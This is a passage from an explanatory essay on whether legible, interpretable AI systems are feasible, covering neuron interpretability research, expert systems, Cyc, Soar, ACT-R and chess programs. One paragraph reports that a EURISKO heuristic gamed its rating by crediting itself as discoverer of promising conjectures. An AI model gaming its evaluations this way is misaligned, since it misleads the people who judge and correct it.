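The second step depends on how much data there is. In their formula, the main part of the gap grows with the square root of the variance and shrinks with the square root of the number of data points. In the example, about four times as many data points would therefore cancel the effect of the noise. Noise favours simple models mainly when data are scarce, as with hospital patients or released prisoners, and much less when a developer can train on trillions of words.

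When there is little noise, the Rashomon set can be tiny. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of labels generated by a complicated function with no randomness. A model then has to reproduce the function closely, and a simple one usually can't. The same problem arises when someone tries to imitate a trained network with a simpler model, because the network's outputs are labels that contain no noise. This is one reason it can be harder to explain an existing model simply than to find a different, simple model that performs as well. Rao's theorem applies only to explaining an existing model.

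Clean data don't always require a complicated model. Almost any method does well on a standard, low-noise collection of handwritten digits because the different digits look so unlike one another. Most photographs are harder to classify, even though people usually agree about what is in them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the conflict between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful features. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some kinds of interpretability into vision systems without losing accuracy.

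The noise argument applies only partly to language. The next word in a text is often partly random, but a computer program or mathematical proof either works or doesn't. Developers also have so much text that a large model can learn very faint patterns reliably. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a small, simple equivalent of a frontier model.

Legg's theorem and the Rashomon argument are therefore compatible. A simple model can do well if it has one narrow job, is allowed to make a few more mistakes than the best model, and faces outcomes that are partly random. A system that has to do thousands of different jobs, many with definite right answers, will need to hold a lot of information. A legible system at the frontier would probably be very long, so its feasibility depends on whether people can read its parts.

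### From numbers to words

People who have worked on speech or vision often doubt that the parts can be readable. A camera delivers a colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels as three million numbers, and the system has to turn these into something like "probably an apple, possibly a red ball". In their view, every system that can do this, and every robot that has to find its way around a kitchen, contains at least one big table of numbers that nobody can read.

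The single-unit spam filter avoids the problem because its inputs are words, which already mean something to the person reading its weights. A weight on the brightness of pixel 412,077 means little, because that pixel may show an apple in one picture and a wall in the next. Many early AI researchers could put off the problem because they worked with language or toy planning problems, in which somebody had already turned the world into symbols.

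The argument makes a good case that perception needs a large transformation with learned numbers in it. It shows less convincingly that people couldn't read that transformation. A network can work in stages, and a unit may detect an edge or an eye even though no single pixel means anything. Designers could also confine the unreadable part to perception and let a legible program do the reasoning. Mistakes in perception would still affect the program, but its makers could see how it used the information it received. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on whether units inside learned networks have clear meanings.

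### Whether readable neurons cost capacity

For several years the usual view was that most neurons in a neural network don't each represent a single concept. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) reported that one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them.

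A network with two neurons shows how this could work. Its activity can be plotted as a point, with one neuron on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical. If each neuron stands for one concept, the network can represent two concepts. But it could instead represent three, as arrows of length 1 from the centre, spaced 120 degrees apart. To measure how strongly a concept is present, the network computes how far the current activity extends along that concept's arrow. When only one concept is present, it scores 1 and the others score −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. When two are present, each scores only 0.5. If the concepts rarely occur together, this error does little harm, and the network has gained a third concept. But at least one neuron now helps represent more than one concept, so it has no single meaning.

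If trained networks work like this, a developer who insists on one concept per neuron must drop some concepts or add neurons. Adding neurons may not solve the problem for good, because the list of useful concepts has no obvious end and training would tend to fill the new neurons with ever finer distinctions. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a transparency tax in neural networks. The large amount of compute needed for OpenAI's weight-sparse models seems to fit it, although those models had to meet a stricter demand, that people could trace their connections.

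*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence. Hardly any neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. Engineers have since changed the design of such networks to help the deeper layers learn. With these changes and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this holds more widely, the best-known example of superposition was mostly an engineering problem, and fixing it made the network more readable without making it bigger. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis.

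Language models give similar results. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in an open model adds the name "John" for a question about a password-cracking program and for another about the Bible, first for the program John the Ripper and then for the Gospel writer. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would seem to have two unrelated jobs. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

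These findings considerably weaken the argument that a network with readable neurons must perform much worse, but they don't yet show that anyone can understand a whole network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any moment. Their paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In one layer of the model they studied, 4,096 neurons were available for each word fragment, not counting a part of the network that they left alone. When they kept only the 320 most active neurons in every layer, the loss rose by just 2.9%.

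In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each word fragment, and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Explaining a single prediction by a large model therefore requires following more neurons, even if each is easy to describe.

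The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomed the work but questioned whether it meets the original aims of such research, which included predicting harmful behaviour before anyone sees it. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail on unusual text, and safety researchers worry most about the unusual cases.

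## Hand-built systems that aimed at general intelligence

A legible system at the frontier may have to be very long, and someone would have to write it. For most of AI's history only people could do that, and a few groups spent decades trying. Their systems were smaller and narrower than they had hoped, but they are the best available evidence of where the work gets hard.

### Expert systems

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, compares the "if" part of each rule with a list of current facts. When a rule matches, the engine carries out its "then" part, which usually adds a new fact that may make another rule match. Suppose a customer orders a computer with a disk drive. One rule might add a controller if the drive lacks one, a second might add another cabinet if the controller has no free slot, and a third might add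 a cable to join the second cabinet to the first. A technician can find out why the cable was added by following the rules back to the disk drive.

R1, the best-known commercial expert system, did roughly this for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large American computer maker. DEC's customers could choose from a very wide range of components, and some orders contained parts that wouldn't work together or lacked something essential. Technical editors corrected these orders by hand, which caused a bottleneck. After many attempts to automate the work had failed, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who criticised suggestive names) wrote R1 as a rule-based program, and DEC renamed it XCON. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, it came to configure almost every DEC computer and saved the company $25 million a year.

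Polit's *R1 And Beyond* reports that the program arrived at DEC in 1980 with about 750 rules. Most of the engineers who took it over had no background in AI, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC eventually trained its own maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

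By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year (Soloway et al., 1987, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*). The program still worked well, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC was rewriting it in a new rule language designed to make it easier to maintain.

XCON was a commercial success, and its makers could read every rule. They still struggled to maintain it because the products kept changing and the rules affected one another. Anyone who changed a rule about cabinets, for example, had to consider every other rule that mentioned cabinets.

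Expert systems also failed badly outside their subject. Lenat, the founder of the Cyc project, liked to tell the story of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles. He had truthfully answered its questions about reddish spots, and it had no rule that cars don't get measles.

### Why Lenat started Cyc

Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) became known for programs that were supposed to make discoveries by themselves. The first, the Automated Mathematician of 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new ones. One heuristic said that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly less restrictive concept may be worth examining. The program arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat recognised these and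 supplied their familiar names. After a while the program produced only trivial arithmetic, and adding heuristics helped only for a short time.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also invent new heuristics. In 1981 it designed a fleet for a tournament of the space-war game Traveller. Most players brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, mostly slow, heavily armoured ships with many small missiles, and it won. Lenat had gone through the program's output every morning to remove bad heuristics and add good ones, and he gave himself 60% of the credit. One heuristic earned nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat watched it run and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture.

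EURISKO also stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that people keep having new ideas because they can draw analogies from a vast store of common-sense knowledge, as when a doctor compares treating an infection to fighting a military campaign. He thought a program would need the same knowledge before it could learn much on its own.

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) made a similar argument about reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. A reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to see this, so a program can't get its first common sense from books. Lenat's solution was to write roughly a million pieces of common sense by hand, after which the program could start to learn by reading. He began in 1984, when he thought the chance of success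 was small.

### Writing down common sense

Lenat wanted knowledge so obvious that writers leave it out. For example, people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table. To find such facts, his staff read ordinary texts and asked what the writer expected readers to know already.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a horse that someone leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". Here "its" refers to the horse, but if "roof" replaces "head", it refers to the barn. From this, a member of staff could extract the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalise the first to "animals have heads". Good generalisations saved a lot of typing. Stating separately that no moose is a mouse, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common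 kinds of living thing, would take about a hundred million statements. The staff instead loaded the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

At first they stored knowledge in frames, which are like forms with slots to fill in. A frame for Austin can easily have a slot for its state, but "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things, and "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize" has one attitude inside another. By the late 1980s the team had moved to a logical language called CycL. It has variables, "every" and "some", and it also allows statements about other statements. "People love their children" looks roughly like this in logical notation:

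∀*x* ∀*y* ((is-a(*x*, Person) ∧ parent(*x*, *y*)) → loves(*x*, *y*)).

In words, every person *x* who has a child *y* loves that child. Logic can also distinguish sentences that look alike in English. "Every Swede has a king" means that all Swedes have the same king, while "every Swede has a mother" means that each Swede has a mother, usually a different one.

Almost every assertion in Cyc is true only by default. For example, some parents don't love their children, and a surgeon can see a patient's heart. The team first tried to handle exceptions by giving each assertion a numerical certainty, such as 0.99982. But dozens of people were making up these numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and they could make one rule override another only by adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place. Lenat replaced most of the numbers with plain statements that one assertion is less likely than another.

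When default rules conflict, Cyc collects the arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc prefers the more specific argument and concludes that he speaks Basque.

Each assertion also belongs to a context, known in Cyc as a microtheory. There are Jedi in the *Star Wars* context and none in the real-world context, so the two statements don't clash. Contexts also keep assertions short, since nobody has to write "in the year 2023" in front of every fact about 2023. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts. But somebody has to decide which context each new assertion belongs in, and this could take even a trained person several minutes.

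### One everyday inference

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc could work out whether a parent is smiling. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether that person is smiling. Six common-sense assertions are available:

1. People love their children.
2. People become happy when they learn of a significant accomplishment by someone they love.
3. When something makes you happy, you smile.
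4. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. If you see an event, you know what happened and who did it.
6. A person's daughter is one of their children.

The program starts by assuming the opposite of what it is trying to show, in this case that the parent isn't smiling. It then combines assertions two at a time. It follows from assertions 6 and 1 that people love their daughters, so this parent loves this girl. She had never walked before, according to the description of the scene, so she has accomplished something significant by assertion 4. The parent saw it happen, so the parent knows that she did it by assertion 5. The parent is therefore happy by assertion 2, and smiling by assertion 3. This contradicts the starting assumption, so the program rejects it and answers yes.

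Anyone who asks why the system reached a conclusion can read the whole chain of reasoning, including the source of every assertion. That chain is the actual computation, not an explanation added later. The spam filter's rules were legible in the same way, but on a much smaller scale.

The chain is still only a strong argument, because each assertion has exceptions. Lenat and Marcus warn that a long chain of logic can go wrong when each step is only usually true. Cyc's arguments often ran to 100 steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, a conclusion that rested on 100 steps would hold only about 37% of the time.

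### Why one general reasoner wasn't enough

The example works easily because it has only six assertions. With tens of millions, the program has to find the few that matter, and the more a logical language can express, the harder the search becomes. Most symbolic systems avoid the problem by using a simpler language. Lenat refused, because he thought a simpler language couldn't express what people say to each other every day.

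His team instead wrote special-purpose reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover might have to work through dozens of links, from city to state to country and so on. One special-purpose reasoner stores all such chains in advance and looks up the answer in a single step. Another solves quadratic equations with the usual formula, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc applies the fastest reasoner that can make some progress on a question, then opens what remains to all of them. It had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

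Cyc's general theorem prover was meant as a last resort. Lenat eventually noticed that, over decades, it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team switched it off in the early 2010s, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Cyc's staff often built new reasoners with help from experts. If Cyc solved a problem correctly but too slowly, the staff showed its chain of reasoning to people who did the job quickly and asked how they avoided so many steps. The staff then turned the answer into code, sometimes with a new way of storing the relevant knowledge. They therefore had to write down both the facts and how to reason about them efficiently, one subject at a time, which made the system much less tidy than "facts plus logic" suggests. One former employee, writing anonymously online, complained that parts of the code did the same job as others from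 20 years earlier, and that nobody had marked which ones still worked. Each conclusion had a readable explanation, but it is less clear that anyone understood the whole program.

### The planned effort and the actual one

In 1985 Lenat and his colleagues planned to encode about 30,000 encyclopedia articles in Cyc by 1993, which they thought would take 150 person-years. They soon switched from the articles' contents to the common sense that readers need to understand them. By 1995 they had spent about 100 person-years and entered about a million general assertions. Lenat wrote that Cyc was close to being able to learn from text, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

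In *Cyc*, a 2025 history, Yuxi Liu estimates that the project took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million assertions. The average pace rose from about 10,000 assertions per person-year in the first decade to about 15,000 over the whole project. If existing knowledge had made new knowledge much easier to add, the pace should have risen far more. Liu also finds that the cost per assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. Existing knowledge may have started to make new knowledge cheaper to enter, but by then the staff were probably entering more rules for particular customers, which are easier to formalise because somebody has often already written them down.

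Cyc began inside a research consortium that several companies had set up. In the mid-1990s Lenat turned it into a company, Cycorp, which supported itself for decades on government and commercial contracts. Impatient backers were therefore not the main reason Cyc never became a general intelligence.

### Why Cyc never learned by reading

To learn from a book, Cyc would have to translate English into CycL. The reverse is fairly easy, because the meaning of each word in a logical statement is already fixed, and templates can turn the statement into stiff but readable English. English writers leave most of this meaning for the reader to work out, so Cyc would have to decide whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure for sheep, whom "they" refers to and whether the writer is joking.

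Cyc's common sense was supposed to settle such questions, and it helped to some extent. In 1994 Cyc's developers reported that it could parse the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006 they tested a system that translated sentences into CycL and used Cyc to check the results. Human reviewers judged about half of its output correct. A program that added facts with that accuracy would fill its knowledge base with mistakes, and one false general assertion can lead to many false conclusions. So people went on checking, and in 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that staff still reviewed each new assertion by hand to see whether it was true by default, whether it was general enough and which contexts it belonged in.

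Liu suspects a deeper problem, that much of what sentences convey cannot be translated into a language like CycL. Lenat conceded that even English might not be able to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. If Liu is right, better translation software would have helped Cyc read contracts and manuals, but Cyc would still have missed much of what people learn from other texts.

Lenat and Marcus were more hopeful, and suggested that language models could do the translating. They asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL. The result mistakenly made the date the thing that touched the object, though it looked impressive at first sight. They thought Cyc might still be able to repair such drafts more easily than it could translate from scratch. Language models have become far better since then, so translation may no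 longer be the main obstacle. A person or program would still have to find the right context for each new assertion and decide what to do when it contradicts an old one.

### What Cyc was good for

In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc, and a company called Lucid began to sell it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes two uses. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors who needed patients for a study could type a request in English, and Cyc would pick suitable patients and give its reasons. Banks and financial firms wanted help finding insider trading. Cyc flagged one possible case because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and its knowledge base contained the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. American military and intelligence agencies were also important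 customers, and one project collected more than 200,000 assertions about terrorist groups and attacks.

Liu argues that all the known commercial uses of Cyc relied on ordinary methods from expert systems and databases, and that nothing suggests its common sense gave it an advantage over its competitors. But Lenat said in 2019 that the Cleveland project had needed only 120,000 new assertions, 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already there. This suggests that the general knowledge helped somewhat, though nobody outside the company could test that by removing the common sense and seeing whether the answers got worse.

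Lenat and Marcus defended Cyc mainly on grounds of trust. They argued that in fields such as medicine, a system should be able to give its reasons and the source of each one, as Cyc can. In one genetics project, researchers had found many statistical links between mutations and diseases, most of them probably coincidences. Cyc looked for a causal chain that could explain each link, such as a mutation near a gene whose protein affects a reaction that, ten steps later, weakens the bones. The chains often led to further predictions, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D, which the researchers could check in patients' records. Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine Cyc with language models rather than replace them, so that Cyc would reject the model's false statements and supply common sense that people rarely write down. Their examples of foolish errors come from the chatbots of 2023, which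 are several generations old, but their argument about explanations doesn't depend on those examples.

In a tribute after Lenat's death, Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for joining symbolic AI to neural networks, called Cyc neither a success nor a failure. He quoted Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University, as saying that no other knowledge base captures so much of the range of human thought. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that anything worth calling AI needs a lot of knowledge about the world.

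Most other researchers ignored the project. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be because Cyc was a closed system. Cycorp released a small part of it to the public in 2001 and withdrew that part in 2017. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist sympathetic to the symbolic approach, wrote in 2016 that people asked to name something interesting Cyc had done largely could not.

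### Soar

Lenat believed that intelligence depends almost entirely on knowledge and needs no special machinery to control it. Other researchers started with the machinery and built cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a framework of memories and procedures that stays the same from task to task, and its users add the knowledge that each task requires.

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built the first version of Soar in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Soar's working memory describes the current situation, and its long-term memory holds if-then rules, facts and records of past experience. As *Score* (2023) explains, the rules can add conclusions to the description and suggest what to do next, but only an operator can make other changes to it. An operator is a single action, such as filling a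 jug.

Soar works in a repeating decision cycle. It takes in new information from its surroundings, and then rules fire until no more of them apply. Some of these rules propose operators, and others compare the proposed operators. Soar then selects one operator, applies it and sends any commands to the outside world.

*NL2GenSym* (2025) illustrates the cycle with the water jug problem. In one version, the goal is to get exactly one gallon into a three-gallon jug, using a five-gallon jug and a tap. Both jugs start empty, so the rules propose two operators, filling the large jug and filling the small one. If no rule prefers either, Soar can't choose and reaches an impasse. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists the types of impasse, which include a tie like this one, conflicting preferences and having no operator to choose from.

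Soar responds by creating a substate, a smaller problem whose goal is to resolve the impasse. It uses the same decision cycle there, and if it reaches another impasse, it creates another substate. Here it could try both moves on an internal copy of the jugs. If it fills the small jug, empties it into the large one, fills it again and pours until the large jug is full, one gallon remains in the small jug. Soar would then return to the original problem with a preference for filling the small jug.

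Soar also learns from resolving an impasse, through a process called chunking. It traces which features of the original situation the answer depended on and makes them the conditions of a new rule. In a water-jug puzzle, for example, the rule might be to prefer filling the small jug first when both jugs are empty and the goal is one gallon in the small jug. The next time those conditions hold, the rule fires at once and Soar avoids the impasse. A programmer can read the new rule and see which reasoning produced it, so Soar remains legible as it learns.

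Chunking's main limitation is that it mostly speeds up conclusions Soar could already reach slowly. Soar can solve the jug puzzle because someone has written rules for what happens when water is poured. If the jug has a leak that no rule covers, Soar can't discover it by reasoning longer. Later versions of Soar added other forms of learning, including learning from rewards, but people still have to write most of the knowledge for a demanding task.

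Soar's most impressive application was TacAir-Soar, a set of simulated pilots for military training. In a 48-hour exercise in 1997, they flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft, followed orders that arrived in mid-flight and coordinated with one another. They used more than 5,000 rules. Developers had to get the knowledge for these rules from air combat experts and put it into Soar's format, much as XCON's developers had done with knowledge about computer parts.

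### ACT-R

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon, is meant instead to reproduce how people think, including how long they take and what mistakes they make. It has separate modules for vision, hand movements, the current goal and memory for facts. Each module passes information through a buffer that can hold only one small bundle at a time. ACT-R also has a central set of if-then rules and applies one rule about every 50 milliseconds. These rules have access to the buffers but not to what goes on inside the modules. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) points out that Soar has no such limit on what its rules can access.

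Whether ACT-R can recall a fact, and how quickly, depends on a number called the fact's activation. For a fact *i*, the standard formula is

*A*ᵢ = ln(Σⱼ *t*ⱼ^(−*d*)) + Σₖ *W*ₖ*S*ₖᵢ + noise.

The first part covers past use of the fact. Each *t*ⱼ is the time since one use, and *d*, usually 0.5, sets how fast the effect of that use fades. The second part covers the present situation. Each item *k* the system is attending to has a weight *W*ₖ and a strength of association *S*ₖᵢ with the fact, so seeing a picture of Paris makes it easier to recall the capital of France. The noise accounts for how people sometimes forget something and remember it a moment later.

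The time to recall the fact is *F*·e^(−*A*ᵢ), where *F* is a constant that researchers fit to data. Suppose that someone used a fact 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago, and that context and noise have no effect. The terms in the sum are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8. If *F* is 0.4 seconds, recall takes 0.4/0.8, or half a second. Ten minutes later the sum has fallen to about 0.12, so recall would take about 3.4 seconds. If the activation has dropped below a set threshold by then, recall fails.

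Psychologists have used formulas like this to match human response times and error rates in many experiments, on tasks from mental arithmetic to driving. Anderson's group also used the theory to build tutoring programs for mathematics. Many American schools have used these programs, which compare a student's steps with rules for correct and mistaken ways of solving a problem.

These achievements are evidence about human psychology more than about general AI. An ACT-R model of arithmetic is about as slow and error-prone as a person. Researchers usually write a new model for each kind of experiment, and they can adjust constants such as *F* until the results fit. ACT-R shows that a legible system can predict human behaviour well in a small area, but nobody has combined the models into one that can do everything a person can do.

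### Where the architectures stand now

Researchers still use and develop both systems. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which takes most of its starting assumptions from this tradition, reports that Soar can still only partly reason about its own thinking, mostly about its choice of actions. Much recent work connects the old architectures to language models, which can supply the knowledge that people used to write.

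*CogRec* (2025) does this in a product recommendation system. When Soar reaches an impasse because its rules aren't sufficient, the program queries a language model for advice on the problem. Chunking then turns the advice into a permanent rule, so Soar can handle similar cases without another query. *NL2GenSym* goes further and uses language models to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language.

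Such hybrids may remove a lot of the manual work, but their makers know less about why the system has the rules it does. A person can read the new rule in CogRec and predict what it will do. When Soar resolves an impasse by itself, the person can also see why the rule is there. But the reason for a rule supplied by a language model lies in an opaque network, so somebody has to check separately whether the rule is any good.

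OpenCog Hyperon is the most ambitious recent project of this kind. Ben Goertzel leads the project, which rebuilds his earlier OpenCog system. Hyperon keeps facts, rules and programs in one large store of linked symbols. It has its own programming language, MeTTa, in which programs can inspect and rewrite other programs. Goertzel wants logical reasoning, evolutionary search and neural networks to work together on this store. The developers released an early test version in 2024, but so far Hyperon is mainly a set of tools for building a general intelligence. Whether people could understand the result would depend on what the store contained, especially if the system had written most of it.

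### How much the histories prove

XCON and Cyc ran into similar trouble, even though one had a narrow job and the other was supposed to cover everything. In both, people could write individual rules that worked as intended in the cases they had thought of. Finding all the rules, keeping them up to date and foreseeing how they would interact took far more work. An early version of Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it had melted, because its staff had entered that bronze stays bronze when it melts but had not thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape. Khripin's programmer could predict that a detector based on green pixels would miss bare trees, but had only one rule to think about.

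This agrees with the earlier argument that people can't put much of their knowledge into words. But the evidence comes from a handful of projects, and no one ran them as experiments. Cyc differed from today's language models in its method, funding, secrecy and the convictions of its founder, so we can't attribute its failure to legibility alone. Cycorp never published results on the standard tests that would have allowed a comparison. The cognitive architectures are also hard to judge because, as *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) notes, programs built on them usually show only some of the abilities that the architecture is supposed to have in theory.

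The projects were also small. Cyc cost $200 million over 40 years, which is of the same order of magnitude as training a single large language model in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Nobody knows what a hand-built system could do with a hundred times Cyc's budget, but Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and there were more layers of management. If that is typical, hiring more people to write rules would not have been enough, and a better-funded Cyc would have needed a different way to produce them.

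## Contests between hand-built and learned systems on the same task

Cyc was never compared with a learned system on a shared test, but people have scored hand-built and learned systems on the same tasks in chess, speech recognition and translation. The best-known interpretation of those scores is a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn from rewards).

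### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that methods that can use more computing overtake the rest, because the price of computing has fallen exponentially for decades. He says that most researchers work as if the computing available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge of the subject would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But far more computing becomes available over a slightly longer time than a typical research project.

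Sutton argues that built-in knowledge nearly always helps at first, and that researchers enjoy adding it. Later the gains level off, and the additions make the program more complicated and less able to use extra computing. He names search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning as methods that seem to keep improving as computing grows. His examples are chess, the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, because the world is endlessly complex.

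Sutton's essay is about built-in human knowledge, not legibility. A search program can use enormous computing power while its programmer understands every step, and the single-unit spam filter was both learned and readable. A developer could therefore accept Sutton's whole account of AI's history and still hope to build a legible system, as long as its contents came from search or learning. If Sutton is right, writing the contents by hand, as Cyc's staff did, won't work.

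### Deep Blue

A classical chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores each position it reaches. *Chess* (Cafiero, 2026) starts with the simplest scoring rule, which counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts the opponent's total. The program assumes that each side will choose its best move.

A chess program using alpha-beta search can choose a move without examining every line of play. Suppose it has found one move for White that keeps the game level whatever Black does. If it then finds that Black can answer a second move by winning a knight, it can drop that move without looking at Black's other replies, because one good reply is enough to make the move worse than the first.

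In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 480 purpose-built chess chips that examined an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match. In three minutes it could look about 12 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and much further along forcing lines.

The machine combined massive search with a lot of human knowledge of chess, though Sutton treats the match as a victory for search over human understanding. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, and people had chosen most of these and their values by hand. An earlier version that recognised about 6,400 had lost to Kasparov in 1996. The team then decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch improving how the machine scored positions. In their slides for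 Hot Chips, a chip design conference, they called chip speed secondary and set the goal of including every scoring term from chess books.

One of the patterns concerns rooks, which move in straight lines and are usually stronger on a file (a column of the board) that their own pawns don't block. But a blocking pawn that can capture an enemy pawn may soon leave the file, so Deep Blue gave a rook behind such a pawn about half the value of a rook on an unblocked file. Campbell and colleagues write that this was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

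The new machine also had more than twice as many chips as the old one, and each was faster. Kasparov never played the new hardware with the old scoring, so nobody knows how much each improvement contributed. When the team used a program to tune the values for pawns that shelter the king, they found that the values experts had set by hand were all too low.

### What a hand-written evaluation contained

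A chess program's evaluation is the part that scores positions. Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers since 2008, probably had the best hand-written evaluation ever made. Its 2020 code, which is in Debian's public software archive, gives most terms one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and blends the two as pieces leave the board.

In the middlegame a rook earns 19 points if its file has no pawns of its own side, and 48 if the file has no pawns at all. It also earns points for the useful squares it attacks, for example 3 for four squares and 41 for ten. Suppose a rook stuck behind its own pawn, with four useful squares, moves to a file with no pawns, where it has ten. Its score rises by 48 + (41 − 3) = 86 points. A pawn is worth roughly 130, so if nothing else changed, the program would give up half a pawn's worth of points for this improvement, but not a whole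 pawn.

Other terms cover features such as trapped rooks, exposed kings and knights that no enemy pawn can drive away. A chess player can see the reason for each. The exact values are harder to justify, because the developers tuned them through huge numbers of automatic test games, and nobody could say why the bonus is 48 and not 45. But a programmer could find out which terms made the program prefer a move and predict how changing one would affect the score.

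### AlphaZero

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess without any hand-built chess knowledge beyond the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero started with the rules, a neural network with random weights, and a search procedure. For any position *s*, the network outputs a vector **p** of move probabilities and an estimate *v* of the game's result.

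The procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, searches the tree of possible games repeatedly. Each time, the program follows moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it hasn't yet tried often. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's estimate of that position to update the average for every move along the way. After many searches, it plays a move that it has tried often.

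Looking ahead usually gives better judgements than the network's first guess, so the results of the search can serve as training data. AlphaZero played against itself and adjusted its weights *θ* to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The first term compares the predicted result with the actual result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second is smaller when the network's move probabilities are closer to **π**, the share of the search spent on each move. The last term keeps the weights from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training targets for the network.

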